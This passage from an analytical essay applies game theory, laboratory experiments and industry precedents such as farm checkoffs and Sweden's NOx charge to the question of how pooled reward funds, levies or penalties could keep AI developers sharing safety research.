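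A developer qualifies for the reward fund described so far by releasing something its rivals can use, but gets nothing for using what they release. The fund therefore rewards production, whereas the threshold result applies most naturally to adoption. To get a group of developers over a weakest-link threshold, the fund would have to count adopting a specified method as a contribution. The condition for lasting cooperation would then compare *p* with the cost of using the method, including any delay or loss of performance. That cost recurs with each new model.

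The condition would also have to hold for each developer. A company's *p* reflects what it stands to lose, not the harm to society. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* said in 2025 that a sudden $20 billion liability could plausibly bankrupt startups such as Mistral and Cohere. A company that can't pay for the damage it causes has less reason to prevent it, and with a weakest-link good, one such company is enough to keep the group below the threshold.

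Some developers whose cooperation is needed may not belong to the group. Casper and colleagues report estimates that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail the frontier by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. If a safeguard against misuse works only when every capable model has it, five frontier developers that all adopt it will get at most about a year of protection before an open-weight model without it catches up. After that, the safeguard needs more adopters than the fund has members, so none of the five can keep the group above the threshold by continuing to contribute.

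## Which changes to the rules would stop free riding on the fund?

If cooperation can't outlast the fund, the fund has to last, and developers need a reason to keep paying into it. Under the original rules, they have no such reason once the number of contributors exceeds the fund multiplier. Several changes to the rules would fix this, but most require something the original fund didn't need, such as a permanent donor, the power to tax or a way to keep information secret.

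### Larger shares for funders

The mildest change is to give funders a larger share of the payout. Suppose a funder's share is *w* times a non-funding contributor's. If *w* is 2, and there are two funders and one non-funding contributor, each funder gets two fifths of the payout and the other contributor gets one fifth. Sasaki and colleagues included such a weight in their 2015 model but set it to 1 for simplicity. Neither they nor Sasaki and Uchida work out how large *w* must be to stop free riding, but it follows from Sasaki and Uchida's payoffs.

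If all *m* contributors pay in, each receives *r'c'* and has *c'*(*r'* − 1) left after its own payment. A company that stops paying still draws on the other *m* − 1 payments, but with a weight of 1 against everyone else's *w*. It does at least as well by paying if

$$c'(r'-1) \ge \frac{c'r'(m-1)}{1+w(m-1)}$$

which rearranges to

$$w \ge \frac{r'}{r'-1} - \frac{1}{m-1}$$

The minimum weight does not depend on the size of the payment. With five contributors and a multiplier of 2.5, the weight has to be at least 1.42, so a funder must get at least 42 percent more than a non-funding contributor. With a multiplier of 1.2, it has to be at least 5.75, because the surplus on a company's own payment is then small compared with what it can get from the other four companies' payments.

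Getting companies to resume paying takes a larger weight than keeping them paying. If four companies share research without paying, a fifth contributor that pays in makes a profit on its payment only if *w* is greater than (*m* − 1)/(*r'* − 1). For five contributors, the two conditions give these weights:

| Fund multiplier | Weight that keeps all five paying | Weight that gets one to pay when the other four don't |
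|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5.75 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 2.75 | 8 |
| 2.0 | 1.75 | 4 |
| 2.5 | 1.42 | 2.67 |
| 4.0 | 1.08 | 1.33 |

If the weight is between the values in the two columns, one funder's mistake can give the others a reason to stop paying. With a multiplier of 2.5 and a weight of 1.5, five funders have no reason to stop. But if one stops by mistake, each of the other four would earn slightly more by stopping too. A weight of 3 removes this danger, because paying is then the better choice for a contributor whatever the others do.

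With the heavier weight, companies may share less research. In the example where research and payments cost 0.1 each, a company that shares research alongside four funders receives 0.111 at a weight of 2 but only 0.077 at a weight of 3. If it gets nothing from its own research, it stops sharing at a weight of 3 because the reward no longer covers the cost. A small developer with good safety researchers and no spare cash could be in this position.

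Whoever supplies the surplus would also pay more. Under the original rules, the surplus shrinks as the companies pay less. If all five companies keep paying, the surplus is 0.75 in every round, for research that costs them 0.5.

### Paying only those who pay

The largest share the rules can give funders is everything, so that only funders are rewarded. Each member then receives *r'c'* however many others there are, so the fund no longer collapses as it grows. Szolnoki and Perc (2015) simulated funds with this rule in *Antisocial pool rewarding does not deter public cooperation*, and players who didn't pay died out whenever the multiplier was above 1. *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* found that exclusion can spread through a population of free riders if it takes few resources and works reliably. That can be difficult in other settings, but a reward fund can meet the condition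 easily because its accounts show who has paid.

But once everyone pays, the members' own money has very little effect. Suppose a research contribution and a payment into the fund each cost $10 million, and the multiplier is 2.5. Each company gets back $25 million, of which $10 million was its own and $15 million came from outside. A donor could get the same result by granting $15 million to each company that shares research. The payment into the fund would serve only as a deposit, which a company loses if it pays in and then shares nothing.

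Without the donor, the fund would only return the members' own money. Exclusion therefore stops free riding on the fund but does not determine who supplies the surplus.

### Why a team may need an outsider

The problem with balanced budgets is more general. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that teams may need an outsider to run an incentive scheme that doesn't pay out everything the team produces. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the proof, in which team members choose how hard to work and everyone can see their joint output but not who did what.

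Suppose one of five members works slightly less than the efficient amount and output falls by a dollar. That member saves about a dollar's worth of effort at the efficient level, so its pay must fall by at least a dollar to deter it. Since nobody knows who slacked, everyone's pay must fall by that much, or at least five dollars in total. But output fell by only one dollar, so a balanced budget allows total pay to fall by only one dollar. No rule that pays out the whole output can therefore get everyone to work efficiently.

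The solution is to let an outsider keep whatever money the team's members don't receive. Suppose the efficient effort costs each member $10 million and the team's output is then worth $100 million. A contract could pay each member $15 million if output reaches $100 million and nothing if it falls short. A member who slacks saves at most $10 million and loses $15 million. If the members kept the unpaid money, they would be tempted to divide it among themselves after falling short, and the threat of getting nothing would no longer deter slacking.

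Published safety research doesn't produce revenue that an outsider could withhold, but companies could put up deposits instead. Each of the five might leave $15 million with a third party, which would return the money only if their joint research met an agreed standard. Nobody would have to supply a surplus. But if the third party could keep forfeited deposits, it would gain $75 million if the research failed. A company that slacked would save $10 million and lose its $15 million deposit, so the third party might persuade it to cause a failure with a bribe of a little over $5 million. The agreement would have to send forfeited deposits to someone with no influence over the result.

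Holmstrom's solution doesn't generally work when members dislike risk, according to Rasmusen (1987) in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*. He describes a "massacre" contract that balances the budget by punishing all but one member after a bad result, though rival companies seem unlikely to sign one. *Joint Production in Teams* finds that a balanced budget can generally work if output has enough separate dimensions. With five members who each make one decision about effort, two dimensions are enough. A group of developers might therefore do better to measure several research results separately than to give the whole program one score.

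### A compulsory levy

If the fund can see which companies contributed, it can take the reward money from those that didn't. Suppose every developer has to pay a levy *t*, and the fund divides the proceeds equally among the *m* developers that share research. Contributing is worthwhile, with *B* constant, if

$$\frac{nt}{m} > c$$

Each contributor's share is smallest when all *n* developers contribute. Each then gets back exactly the levy, *t*, so everyone contributes if *t* is larger than *c*. In the linear game, *t* only has to exceed *c*(1 − *r/n*). Neither case requires outside money.

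Suppose five developers each pay a levy of $12 million, and the research they are meant to share costs each of them $10 million. If all five share, each gets its $12 million back and pays only for its own research. If one refuses, it saves $10 million but doesn't get its levy back. The other four then receive $15 million each, $3 million of which comes from the developer that refused.

Smaller levies support fewer contributors, or none. With *B* constant, a levy of $7 million supports three contributors, $3 million supports one, and $1 million raises too little to cover even one company's research. The same lower limit applies to the random groups in Sasaki's model, where nobody contributes if the pot is worth less than *c/n* per participant.

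The levy also starts without any coordination, since the first company to share research would collect the whole $60 million.

The drawback is that the levy must be compulsory, which requires the power to tax. With a public-good multiplier of 3, each $10 million contribution is worth $6 million to every developer. If all five contribute, each is $20 million better off than if none did. A company that escaped the levy and shared nothing would gain $24 million from the other four, so each has an incentive to opt out. Sasaki found that letting players opt out does little for cooperation under rewards. In his model, players who opt out also lose the public good. Opting out is more tempting for AI developers, because they can still use published research.

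Instead of relying on the state, developers could sign a contract that takes effect only if all five sign. A company that refused would then gain nothing instead of $24 million. But the other four would each gain $14 million by going ahead without it, so it might doubt that they would abandon the plan. A national levy could also leave some companies free riding. If a government could tax only three of the five, those three would each gain $8 million from the shared research, while the other two would each gain $18 million without paying.

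### Starting with rewards and moving to penalties

In the model by Sasaki and colleagues, voluntary rewards lead to a system of penalties that then replaces them. The model adds two strategies to the original three. Punishers contribute to the public good and pay to fine others, but don't pay into the reward fund. Non-participants stay out of the game and receive a small fixed income.

The main example is the five-player game described earlier, in which contributing and paying into the reward fund each cost 1 and the fund doubles what it receives. A punisher pays only 0.1 to fine each non-contributor in the group 0.16. Contributors who pay for neither rewards nor fines are fined the same amount, but those who pay into the reward fund are exempt.

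Without rewards, punishment can't start from a few volunteers. A lone punisher loses 0.4 on its contribution and 0.1 on its payment, while each non-contributor in its group gains 0.6 from that contribution and loses only 0.16 to the fine.

The rewards change this because punishers get a double share of the reward fund. In a group with one funder and one punisher, the fund pays out 2 and the punisher takes two thirds. After costs, the punisher is about 0.83 better off than if it had done nothing. Punishers are therefore second-order free riders on the reward fund, and they drain it faster than ordinary free riders do, but they leave behind a working system of fines.

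Sasaki and colleagues simulated a population in which 0.01 percent of players were punishers and the rest were a mixture of the original three strategies. The original strategies cycled for a while before punishers slowly took over the whole population. When players could also opt out, punishers still took over, even with funders also starting at 0.01 percent. Funders spread first, and punishers then replaced them. The same basic pattern held when the researchers changed the group size, the multipliers or the way fines worked, and when contributions had diminishing or increasing returns.

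A population of punishers is stable if the fines on a company that breaks the rules exceed what it saves. Writing *d* for the payment toward fines and *f* for the fine that each punisher imposes, a punisher has no reason to become a non-contributor if

$$(n-1)f > c\left(1-\frac{r}{n}\right) + d$$

In the example, the fines add up to 0.64 and the savings to 0.5. A punisher that kept contributing but stopped paying for fines would save only 0.1 and lose the same 0.64. Since everyone obeys, nobody pays a fine. Each player earns 1.9 per round, compared with 2 if everyone contributed without enforcement. The reward fund has disappeared by then, so the donor's help is temporary.

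The system depends on fining companies that contribute research but don't pay for enforcement. When Sasaki and colleagues exempted such contributors from fines, these contributors displaced the punishers and the population went back to cycling. The authority would also need power over companies that never joined, which an association of developers doesn't have. A government could provide that power, but it could then impose the levy directly, without waiting for a reward fund to rise and fall.

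Penalties can also fall on contributors. Sasaki and colleagues allow fines only on free riders, but García and Traulsen (2019), in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, let players punish contributors too. Coordinated punishment still emerged, but antisocial and opportunistic behavior limited its stability.

### Repeated contact and reputation

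These models mostly describe strangers who meet once, whereas frontier developers deal with the same rivals every year. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) gives two simple remedies for free riding in teams, an outsider who breaks the budget and repeated play. In repeated play, members can keep each other working by paying bonuses, which nobody wants to stop paying because that would end the arrangement.

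A donor could similarly threaten to permanently stop matching payments if any company withheld its own. In the earlier example with equal shares, a multiplier of 2.5, and research and payments that cost $10 million each, each of five funders gains $5 million a year if *B* stays constant. A company that keeps its payment gains $10 million that year and nothing afterward. It does better by continuing to pay if it values a dollar of next year's profit at more than 50 cents today. A stable company should meet this condition easily, but it is harder to meet for one that expects to win the race, or go bankrupt, within a year or two.

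Companies that patient may not need the fund. In the linear game with a public-good multiplier of 3, the donor's threat works if a company values next year's dollar at 12.5 cents or more. The companies could instead agree to share research without a fund, and to stop sharing if any of them stops, which works at about 17 cents or more. The fund's main advantage is that a missing payment shows up immediately, whereas rivals may not notice that a company is holding back research. If they took two years to notice, the agreement without a fund would work only at about 41 cents or more.

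Stable relationships can also help players who don't plan ahead. In *Reward and cooperation in the spatial public goods game*, Szolnoki and Perc (2010) placed players on a grid where they interacted with neighbors and copied those who did better. Some contributors paid to reward other contributors nearby. These rewarders survived by forming clusters in which they mostly rewarded one another, even though contributors who gave no rewards would have displaced them in a fully mixed population.

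More generous rewards didn't always produce more cooperation in this model. With a public-good multiplier of 2 and rewards that cost the giver very little, moderate rewards eliminated non-contributors. When the maximum reward in a group rose above about 78 percent of the cost of a contribution, contributors who gave no rewards could free ride on those who did. Non-contributors could then free ride on the contributors who gave no rewards, and all three types survived. Non-contributors disappeared again only above about 87 percent. Five developers that all deal with one another have no separate neighborhoods where clusters could form, so the grid offers them little protection.

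Reputation is more promising. Pal and Hilbe (2022), in *Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding*, model a donor who can help a recipient, who can then reward the donor. Helping gives the recipient a benefit *b*, and rewarding costs the recipient *γ*. Donors know a recipient's habits with probability *λ*. If they help unless they know that they won't get a reward, a recipient who rewards helpers earns *b* − *γ* and one who never rewards earns *b*(1 − *λ*). Rewarding is worthwhile when

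$$\lambda > \frac{\gamma}{b}$$

In Pal and Hilbe's main example, help is worth four times what the reward costs, so donors need to know a recipient's habits more than a quarter of the time. Above this threshold, simulated populations of 100 quickly learned to help and to reward help. Results were similar for larger groups.

A reward fund could make reputations almost perfectly visible by publishing a list of who has paid. Giving developers a way to act on that list is harder. Donors in the model can refuse to help a recipient with a bad reputation, but a developer that publishes its research can't stop a particular rival from reading it. Reputation would therefore work better for things companies share privately, such as findings, staff time or access to their AI models.

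### Rewards in kind

The fund could also reward contributors with private information instead of money, such as data about attacks on AI models. A company that detects a new way of getting around safeguards can warn four rivals with little more effort than it takes to warn one, and each rival gets the full warning. Szolnoki and Perc noted in their 2010 paper that a reward may be worth much more to the recipient than what the giver gives up to provide it.

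Suppose sharing a year's threat data costs a company $2 million and is worth $5 million to each other member. With five members, each company's $2 million produces $20 million of benefits for the other four, a multiplier of 10 without any donor.

A high multiplier doesn't stop free riding here, because none of those benefits go to the company that supplied the data. If every contributor of research could see the data, each would save $2 million by supplying none. Access therefore has to depend on supplying data as well as sharing research. With a research cost of $10 million and *B* constant, membership then has these effects:

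| Members | Value of data each receives | Cost of research and data | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $12 million | −$12 million |
| 2 | $5 million | $12 million | −$7 million |
| 3 | $10 million | $12 million | −$2 million |
| 4 | $15 million | $12 million | $3 million |
| 5 | $20 million | $12 million | $8 million |

Unlike the cash fund, this arrangement is hard to start but easy to sustain. No company profits until four have joined, but from then on each new member makes membership more valuable. Temporary outside money could cover the early losses. In this example, if the companies joined one after another and each donation only had to cover the newcomer's loss on joining, $12 million for the first company, $7 million for the second and $2 million for the third would be enough. The earlier members' losses shrink as the group grows.

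If the group withholds its data, a company outside it may not learn about an attack. That company's users would be less safe, and an accident there could harm the members too. Pal and Hilbe examine rewards that benefit the giver as well as the recipient. Refusing to give such a reward is a form of costly punishment, because the giver also loses the benefit. The model then has equilibria in which nobody cooperates but everyone gets the reward anyway. In simulations, these outcomes were rare and appeared only when players had little chance to build a reputation. Developers could limit the problem by sharing urgent warnings with everyone and reserving less critical material, such as detailed analysis or testing tools, for members.

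### Can non-contributors reward each other?

Companies that don't share safety research could set up their own reward fund, which game theorists call antisocial rewarding. Suppose each group's fund pays only its own funders, each funder pays in $10 million, and the multiplier is 2.5. Funders in both groups then make a net $15 million on their payments, but those that share research also spend $10 million on it, while the others spend nothing.

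dos Santos (2015), in *The evolution of anti-social rewarding and its countermeasures in public goods games*, found that such funds cause cooperation to collapse even when players can also act against second-order free riders. Cooperation survived only if groups of non-contributors did worse at rewarding themselves. This could happen because contributors were better at it, or because the money for rewards came from the public good itself, which left groups of contributors with more to invest.

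Szolnoki and Perc replied in a 2015 paper that contributors need no such advantage if players interact mainly with their neighbors. In a fully mixed population that began with equal numbers of both types of funder, the non-contributors always won when the public-good multiplier was below the group size. Contributors could win only if they began as a majority. On a grid, they could form local majorities by chance and then spread. With a public-good multiplier of 3.5 and groups of five, increasing the multiplier of both funds equally was enough to turn a population of non-contributors into one of contributors.

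dos Santos and Peña (2017), in *Antisocial rewarding in structured populations*, tested that reply with a more general model of local interaction. They found that larger rewards help contributors keep a majority but make it harder for them to gain one. Local interaction could even hurt them. When the public good was worth little and the rewards were large, contributing had to start at a frequency above 61 percent to take over in a mixed population and above 63 percent on a grid. With a more valuable public good, the thresholds were 53 and 25 percent.

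Both of these models assume that a fund with only one member produces no surplus. Dos Santos and Peña note that if a lone member could profit from its own payment, cooperation would never be favored, even in a population of only contributors. This is awkward for Sasaki and Uchida's fund, which can only get started if a lone member profits from its own payment. A lone non-contributor with the same multiplier could pay into a fund of its own and earn as much from it as any contributor earns from theirs.

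The objection is weaker when a donor provides the surplus. A charity that wants more safety research has no reason to match payments among companies that refuse to share any, so those companies' fund would have a multiplier of 1 and earn them nothing. This creates the unequal ability to reward, between companies that share and those that don't, that dos Santos called for. A government-run levy has the same protection.

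Rewards in kind, such as threat data, don't stop free riding on the fund, because companies can trade the data without a donor's permission. Suppose only one of two data-sharing groups requires members to share research. In the linear example, meeting that requirement costs a company $4 million, net of the benefit it gets from its own research, and each additional partner is worth $5 million in data. If each group had two members, a fifth developer would join the one that doesn't require research. If three of the other four developers were already in the research group, the fifth would join that group, because its two extra partners would be worth $10 million.

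## What have experiments with people found?

The players in these models do whatever earns them the most or copy those who earn more. In laboratory experiments, many people give money away even when keeping it would earn them more, which could keep a fund going, but they also tend to cut back when others give less than they do. No published experiment appears to have tested a fund with Sasaki and Uchida's rules, in which players decide whether to pay into a pot before the public goods game and everyone who contributes in the game shares the pot afterward. The closest experiments involve rewards that players give directly to one another, rewards funded by a compulsory tax, and voluntary funds that pay for penalties.

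### Rewards worth no more than they cost

Sefton, Shupp and Walker (2007), in *The Effect of Rewards and Sanctions in Provision of Public Goods*, had students at Indiana University play in fixed groups of four. Each player received six tokens per round. A token was worth 10 cents to a player who kept it, or 5 cents to every member if the player gave it to the group, so the public-good multiplier was 2. After ten rounds, some groups played ten more rounds in which each player received another six tokens and could use them to reward other members. Each 10-cent reward cost the giver 10 cents.

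This corresponds to a fund multiplier of 1, at which selfish players would never pay for rewards. The students paid anyway, but not for long. They spent 41 percent of their extra tokens on rewards in the first of these rounds and 3 percent in the last, when seven of the nine groups gave no rewards at all. Other groups could fine one another at the same one-to-one rate, or use both rewards and fines. Averaging the group data gives these contributions to the public good:

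| What players could do | Average over the second ten rounds | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reward nor fine | 43% | 31% |
| Reward | 59% | 20% |
| Fine | 59% | 51% |
| Reward and fine | 73% | 64% |

Over the ten rounds as a whole, rewards raised contributions as much as fines did. But contributions in the groups with rewards began to fall sharply in the seventh of these rounds and ended no higher than in groups without incentives. Players knew which round would be the last, which probably explains part of the fall, but it doesn't explain why rewards had been declining for much longer. Three more groups played 20 rounds with rewards. These also ended with no rewards and with players giving at most one token in six.

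The students who contributed most to the public good also gave the most in rewards, so contributors were largely paying one another. Sefton and colleagues estimated that receiving one more reward token led a player to contribute about one more token in the next round. That extra contribution was worth 5 cents to the person who had spent 10 cents on the reward, and 5 cents to each of the other two group members, who had spent nothing on it. The reward was therefore good for the group but a loss for the person who paid for it, which is the second-order problem.

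### Rewards worth more than they cost

In *Positive Interactions Promote Public Cooperation* (2009), Rand, Dreber and colleagues made rewards worth three times their cost. Their players, from colleges in the Boston area, also formed fixed groups of four, but they played 50 rounds without knowing when the game would end. In each round they received 20 units and decided how much to put into a public good with a multiplier of 1.6. Each player could then spend 4 units to give any other member 12. Players kept the same identification numbers throughout and could see who had rewarded them.

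Rewards became more common over time. Eight of the 11 groups with rewards reached full contribution, compared with four of the 16 groups without incentives. In five of the groups without incentives, contributions fell to zero. Fines kept contributions about as high as rewards did but left players poorer. The lowest-earning group with rewards earned more than the highest-earning group with fines.

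Second-order free riding was harder here because players could respond to it individually. Pal and Hilbe point out that a player can leave the rewarding to someone else only in groups larger than two. The design in effect split each group of four into six pairs. A player who gave no rewards saved 4 units per partner but risked losing the 12 units each partner might have sent in return.

Exchanging rewards was also more profitable than contributing to the public good. Two players who rewarded each other each gained 8 units, so a player with three such partners gained 24 units per round. Full contribution by everyone raised each player's income by 12 units, from 20 to 32. In one group, contributions to the public good failed while three of the six pairs kept rewarding each other. Rewards had become a separate trade, much like the funds that non-contributors might set up for themselves. Elsewhere,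 players took contributions into account, and only those who gave at least 16 of their 20 units were more likely than not to receive a reward.

Rand and colleagues credit their result to the lasting identities, which gave players a reason to think about the future. But their experiment also differed from the Indiana one in the value of the rewards and in hiding the end of the game, so comparing the two can't show which change mattered most. Their setup is closer to an exchange of private threat data than to a cash fund, because any developer that contributes research can draw on a cash fund, and a funder can't withhold its money from one particular rival that doesn't pay. The researchers also supplied the 8 units of surplus on each reward.

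### Rewards paid from a tax

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) found in *Endogenous rewards promote cooperation* that a reward fund could promote cooperation without outside money. They note that one-to-one rewards between players had consistently failed to stop contributions from declining in previous experiments. In their own experiment, a 20 percent tax on every player's income went into a fund after each round of a public goods game. Each player then decided how to divide a quarter of the fund among the other three members of the group.

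The 64 players, all students at Beijing Normal University, played ten rounds with this arrangement and ten without, using the same endowment and public-good multiplier as in the Boston experiment. Half the groups had the rewards first and half had them second. They contributed these shares of their endowments:

| When the group had rewards | Without rewards | With rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Second ten rounds | 46% | 72% |
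| First ten rounds | 33% | 54% |

The level of "about 70%" that Yang and colleagues report therefore applies only to groups that first played without rewards. But whether groups played with or without rewards first, contributions tended to rise from round to round with rewards and fall without them. On average, players gave half of their share of the fund to the highest contributor among the other three, a third to the next highest and a sixth to the lowest.

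In groups that started with rewards and then lost them, contributions fell from 57 percent in the last five rounds with rewards to 20 percent in the last five rounds without them. The game had no threshold, so this result is consistent with Sasaki and Uchida's prediction that contributions don't outlast the rewards in an ordinary public goods game.

The experiment tests a compulsory levy, not second-order free riding, because nobody could choose not to fund the rewards. Players also couldn't keep the tax money for themselves, so rewarding a high contributor cost them nothing. The results for a levy are encouraging. If players were selfish, contributions under a 20 percent tax couldn't exceed 56 percent in any equilibrium where everyone contributes the same amount, but the groups that played with rewards second contributed 72 percent. In a further treatment, groups that could choose among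 three tax rates also settled on 20 percent, but the chosen rate bound every member, including those who would have preferred to keep their money.

Another way to avoid the funding problem is to make the public good itself the reward, so that nobody has to finance a separate prize. Angelovski, Neugebauer and Servátka (2017) gave larger shares of the good to players who contributed more, and the median player contributed everything throughout. Developers can't ration published research this way, but they could give larger contributors earlier or fuller access to private results.

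### Will people pay for an institution voluntarily?

The closest tests of voluntary funding involve penalties, which raise the same second-order problem as rewards. In *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* (2017), Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu studied how a penalty fund's rules affect people's willingness to pay into it. Groups of four played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, players also received nine tokens to keep or pay into the fund, and had to decide before learning what the others had contributed to the public good.

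The fund fined one player at a time until its money ran out. It might fine only those who gave little to the public good, only those who paid little into the fund, or both, in either order. In the first experiment, where taking a token from a player cost the fund one token, players paid more into funds that first fined those who hadn't paid. Contributions to the public good were highest when the fund fined non-payers first and low contributors second. When it fined low contributors first, it collected too little to fine many non-payers, so paying into it remained unattractive.

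In the second experiment, the researchers tripled every payment into the fund, and the order of the fines no longer mattered. All the groups whose fund fined low contributors first and non-payers second contributed everything from the fourth round onward. A fund that never fined non-payers still did worse, because those fines make paying worthwhile once enough other members pay. Anyone who still doesn't pay is then one of only a few targets.

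The equivalent for a reward fund is to exclude developers that don't pay in, which needs no fines. In Ozono and colleagues' first experiment, the most successful rule didn't make groups richer, partly because players kept paying for penalties after everyone was contributing. A reward fund would avoid this waste because it returns its money to contributors.

Kamei, Putterman and Tyran (2019), in *Civic Engagement as a Second-Order Public Good*, asked people to give up earnings to create the institution itself. Before each round, participants could solve "consumer" puzzles, which earned them money, or "political" puzzles, which helped set up a system of fines against free riders. Participants always earned more by solving consumer puzzles, so a selfish person would have left the political ones to others. Participants still solved enough political puzzles to sustain the system when doing so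 cost them little compared with the benefits of the public good. Contributions did not decline over time as they usually do. Letting participants comment on one another's efforts in small subgroups also helped.

Kamei and colleagues call this a leverage effect, in which people make a small sacrifice to set up an institution that secures much larger contributions. A reward fund has less leverage because its cost grows with every contributor. The willingness to pay that they found may therefore not extend to reward funds, unless a donor covers most of the cost.

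In *Improving voluntary public good provision by a non-governmental, endogenous matching mechanism*, Reif, Rübbelke and Löschel report the experiment closest to a voluntary reward fund. Before playing a public goods game in groups of three, each player could pay toward a scheme that combined rewards with fines. The scheme moved money from members who contributed less than the average of the other two to members who contributed more, and larger payments toward the scheme increased these transfers. Few groups ended up with no scheme, and contributions to the public good were higher than in groups that never had the option.

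However, paying was easy to justify. Each member started with 50 laboratory dollars, and one dollar was enough to set the scheme at half strength, where a member who contributed $10 more than the others' average received $5. According to the payoff formulas, a member who paid that dollar alone would have raised its own earnings from 150 to 164 points, and the other two would also have earned 164, provided that all three then chose the contributions that earned them the most. The result is therefore evidence that people will start an institution when even a lone payer profits, as the first funder does in Sasaki and Uchida's model. It doesn't show that they would keep paying once they could earn more by stopping. The payments also only set the scheme's strength, while the low contributors supplied the money for the rewards.

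### The average effect of rewards

*Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, 2011) combined 187 results from experiments on incentives, 33 of them on rewards. Rewards increased cooperation by 0.51 standard deviations on average. If cooperation follows a bell curve, a typical person in a group with rewards cooperates more than about 70 percent of people in groups without them. Punishment increased cooperation by 0.70 standard deviations, but the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. In public goods games alone, rewards had a smaller effect of 0.34 standard deviations.

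Rewards worked much better in repeated games, where the average effect was 0.81, than in single-round games, where it was 0.16 and too small to rule out chance. This is good news for developers that expect to deal with one another for years.

These averages mostly measure how people respond to rewards, not whether they will pay for them, because the experimenter ran the reward system in most of the reward studies. The averages can also hide changes over time. The Indiana experiment has an effect of 0.87 in the analysis, well above the average, even though contributions had collapsed by its last round.

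Rewards that cost the giver something had an average effect of 0.97, compared with 0.32 for free ones. Balliet and colleagues suggest that people take a costly reward as a sign that the giver cares about the group. If so, members' own payments may be useful even when a donor could provide the same money, because a rival that pays into the fund shows that it takes the project seriously. The evidence for this is thin, though, because only eight results involve costly rewards, and the two largest effects, both about 2, come from games in which players draw on a limited resource instead of contributing to a public good.

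People may also care less about the exact size of a reward than the players in the models do. *The dynamics of human behavior in the public goods game with institutional incentives* (Dong, Zhang and Tao, 2016) found that, on average, players didn't react to the rewards and punishments they experienced. Self-interest and the behavior of other players were enough to explain how contributions changed. In the Beijing experiment, 27 of the 64 students mostly moved their contributions toward the average of the others. Eight were consistently generous, seven mostly gave little, and the rest followed no clear pattern. If funders behave like these players, one prominent funder could encourage others to pay, but if it stopped paying, many others could stop too, even while paying was still profitable.

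### What students can show about companies

Most of these participants were students who played for about an hour and earned modest sums. In Indiana, they earned $28.91 on average. In the penalty-fund experiments, they earned 2,117 yen, according to the working-paper version, Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu's *Does the order of punishment matter?* (2017).

In such experiments, researchers can randomly assign people to groups that differ only in how a fund treats non-payers, then attribute a consistent difference in behavior to that rule. A direct test of the reward fund would be simple to run. Groups of five could play with a fund multiplier of either 2.5 or 6. Selfish players would stop paying at 2.5 once three members contribute, but all five would keep paying at 6. If participants kept paying at 2.5, the reason would have to be goodwill or group pressure.

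The levels of cooperation are much less likely to carry over to companies, since they don't even carry over reliably from one country to another. In Balliet and colleagues' analysis, rewards had an average effect of 0.88 in American studies and 0.16 in Dutch ones, while punishment did not increase cooperation in Russian studies. Rewards also seemed to work better when participants were paid according to their decisions (0.59) than when the money was hypothetical (0.23), although the difference was only borderline statistically significant.

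Students also play with money that researchers have just given them. Harrison and El Mouden (2011), in *Exploring the Effects of Working for Endowments on Behaviour in Standard Economic Games*, question whether people behave the same way in real markets, where they have to earn what they spend. A company's managers would have to justify to investors any money they gave to rivals. Companies may therefore be less generous than the students in Indiana, whose generosity got rewards started but didn't last.

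In other ways, companies have an advantage. They know who their rivals are, can negotiate and sign contracts, and have no fixed last round. These conditions are closer to the Boston experiment, where rewards lasted, than to the Indiana one. But even in Boston, every player was told by computer exactly how much each of the others had contributed. Developers would have to work that out for themselves, and they might disagree about whether a rival's research was worth anything.

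## How have pooled funds fared in other industries?

Companies in several industries have pooled money or effort for a shared benefit, and some of these arrangements have lasted decades. None follows Sasaki and Uchida's rules. In most, paying in is the contribution to the public good, so a company that free rides on the fund also free rides on the project. But they still offer evidence on how companies, rather than students, behave when they can benefit without paying.

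### Making everyone pay

American farmers tried voluntary funds first. When they sold a commodity, they could tick a box to give part of the revenue to research and advertising for it, which is why these programs are called checkoffs. As the programs grew, farmers who hadn't ticked the box benefited too, and Oklahoma Farm Report's *Commodity Checkoffs* (2024) calls this "a classic free-rider problem".

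The remedy was to make the levies compulsory. Florida began taxing citrus growers for advertising in 1935, and a 1966 cotton law created the first modern federal program, with procedures for producers to vote on it. By the mid-1990s, nine out of ten American farmers were paying into at least one program, and voluntary checkoffs supplied only a small share of the money for such promotion. The National Taxpayers Union, which published *Nearly $1 Billion in Mandatory Fees on Agricultural Producers*, wants to reform the levies and complains of weak oversight.

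Compulsion also led to lawsuits from farmers who disliked what they were paying for. In 2001 the Supreme Court struck down the mushroom levy because it forced growers to finance advertising they disagreed with. Disputes over the beef and pork levies reached the Court too, and a 2005 decision seems to have calmed the litigation, according to Zwagerman (2016). AI developers could raise similar objections to a compulsory fund that paid for research they considered useless or slanted toward a rival. The farm levies show that compulsion can raise money, but not that the money will be spent well.

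Sweden offers better evidence on results. In 1992 it began charging large combustion plants 40 kronor for every kilogram of nitrogen oxides they emitted, which contribute to acid rain and respiratory disease. The regulator keeps less than 1 percent of the money and returns the rest to the same plants in proportion to the useful energy they produce (Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner, 2010, *Innovation effects of the Swedish NOx charge*).

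Suppose two plants each produce 100 gigawatt-hours of energy. One emits 300 kilograms per gigawatt-hour and pays 1.2 million kronor, while the other emits 100 kilograms per gigawatt-hour and pays 400,000. Each gets back 800,000, so the dirtier plant loses 400,000 kronor and the cleaner one gains that much. Like the levy-and-refund scheme described earlier, this arrangement needs no outside money, and no plant can collect the refund without paying the charge.

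The refund also made a high charge politically possible. Sterner and Höglund-Isaksson (2006) argue in *Refunded emission payments theory, distribution of costs, and Swedish experience* that polluters resist a tax less when they get the money back. Between 1992 and 2007, emissions per unit of energy at the regulated plants fell by half, from 407 to 205 kilograms per gigawatt-hour. Total emissions stayed at about 15,000 tonnes a year because the scheme expanded from about 200 plants to 400 and their combined energy output rose by 77 percent.

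The charge may not be the only cause of the improvement, since Sweden had already set emission limits for individual plants in 1988. But *Refunded emission payments and diffusion of NOx abatement technologies in Sweden* (Bonilla Londoño, Coria and colleagues, 2015) found that the charge had a significant effect on the adoption of equipment that removes the pollutants after combustion.

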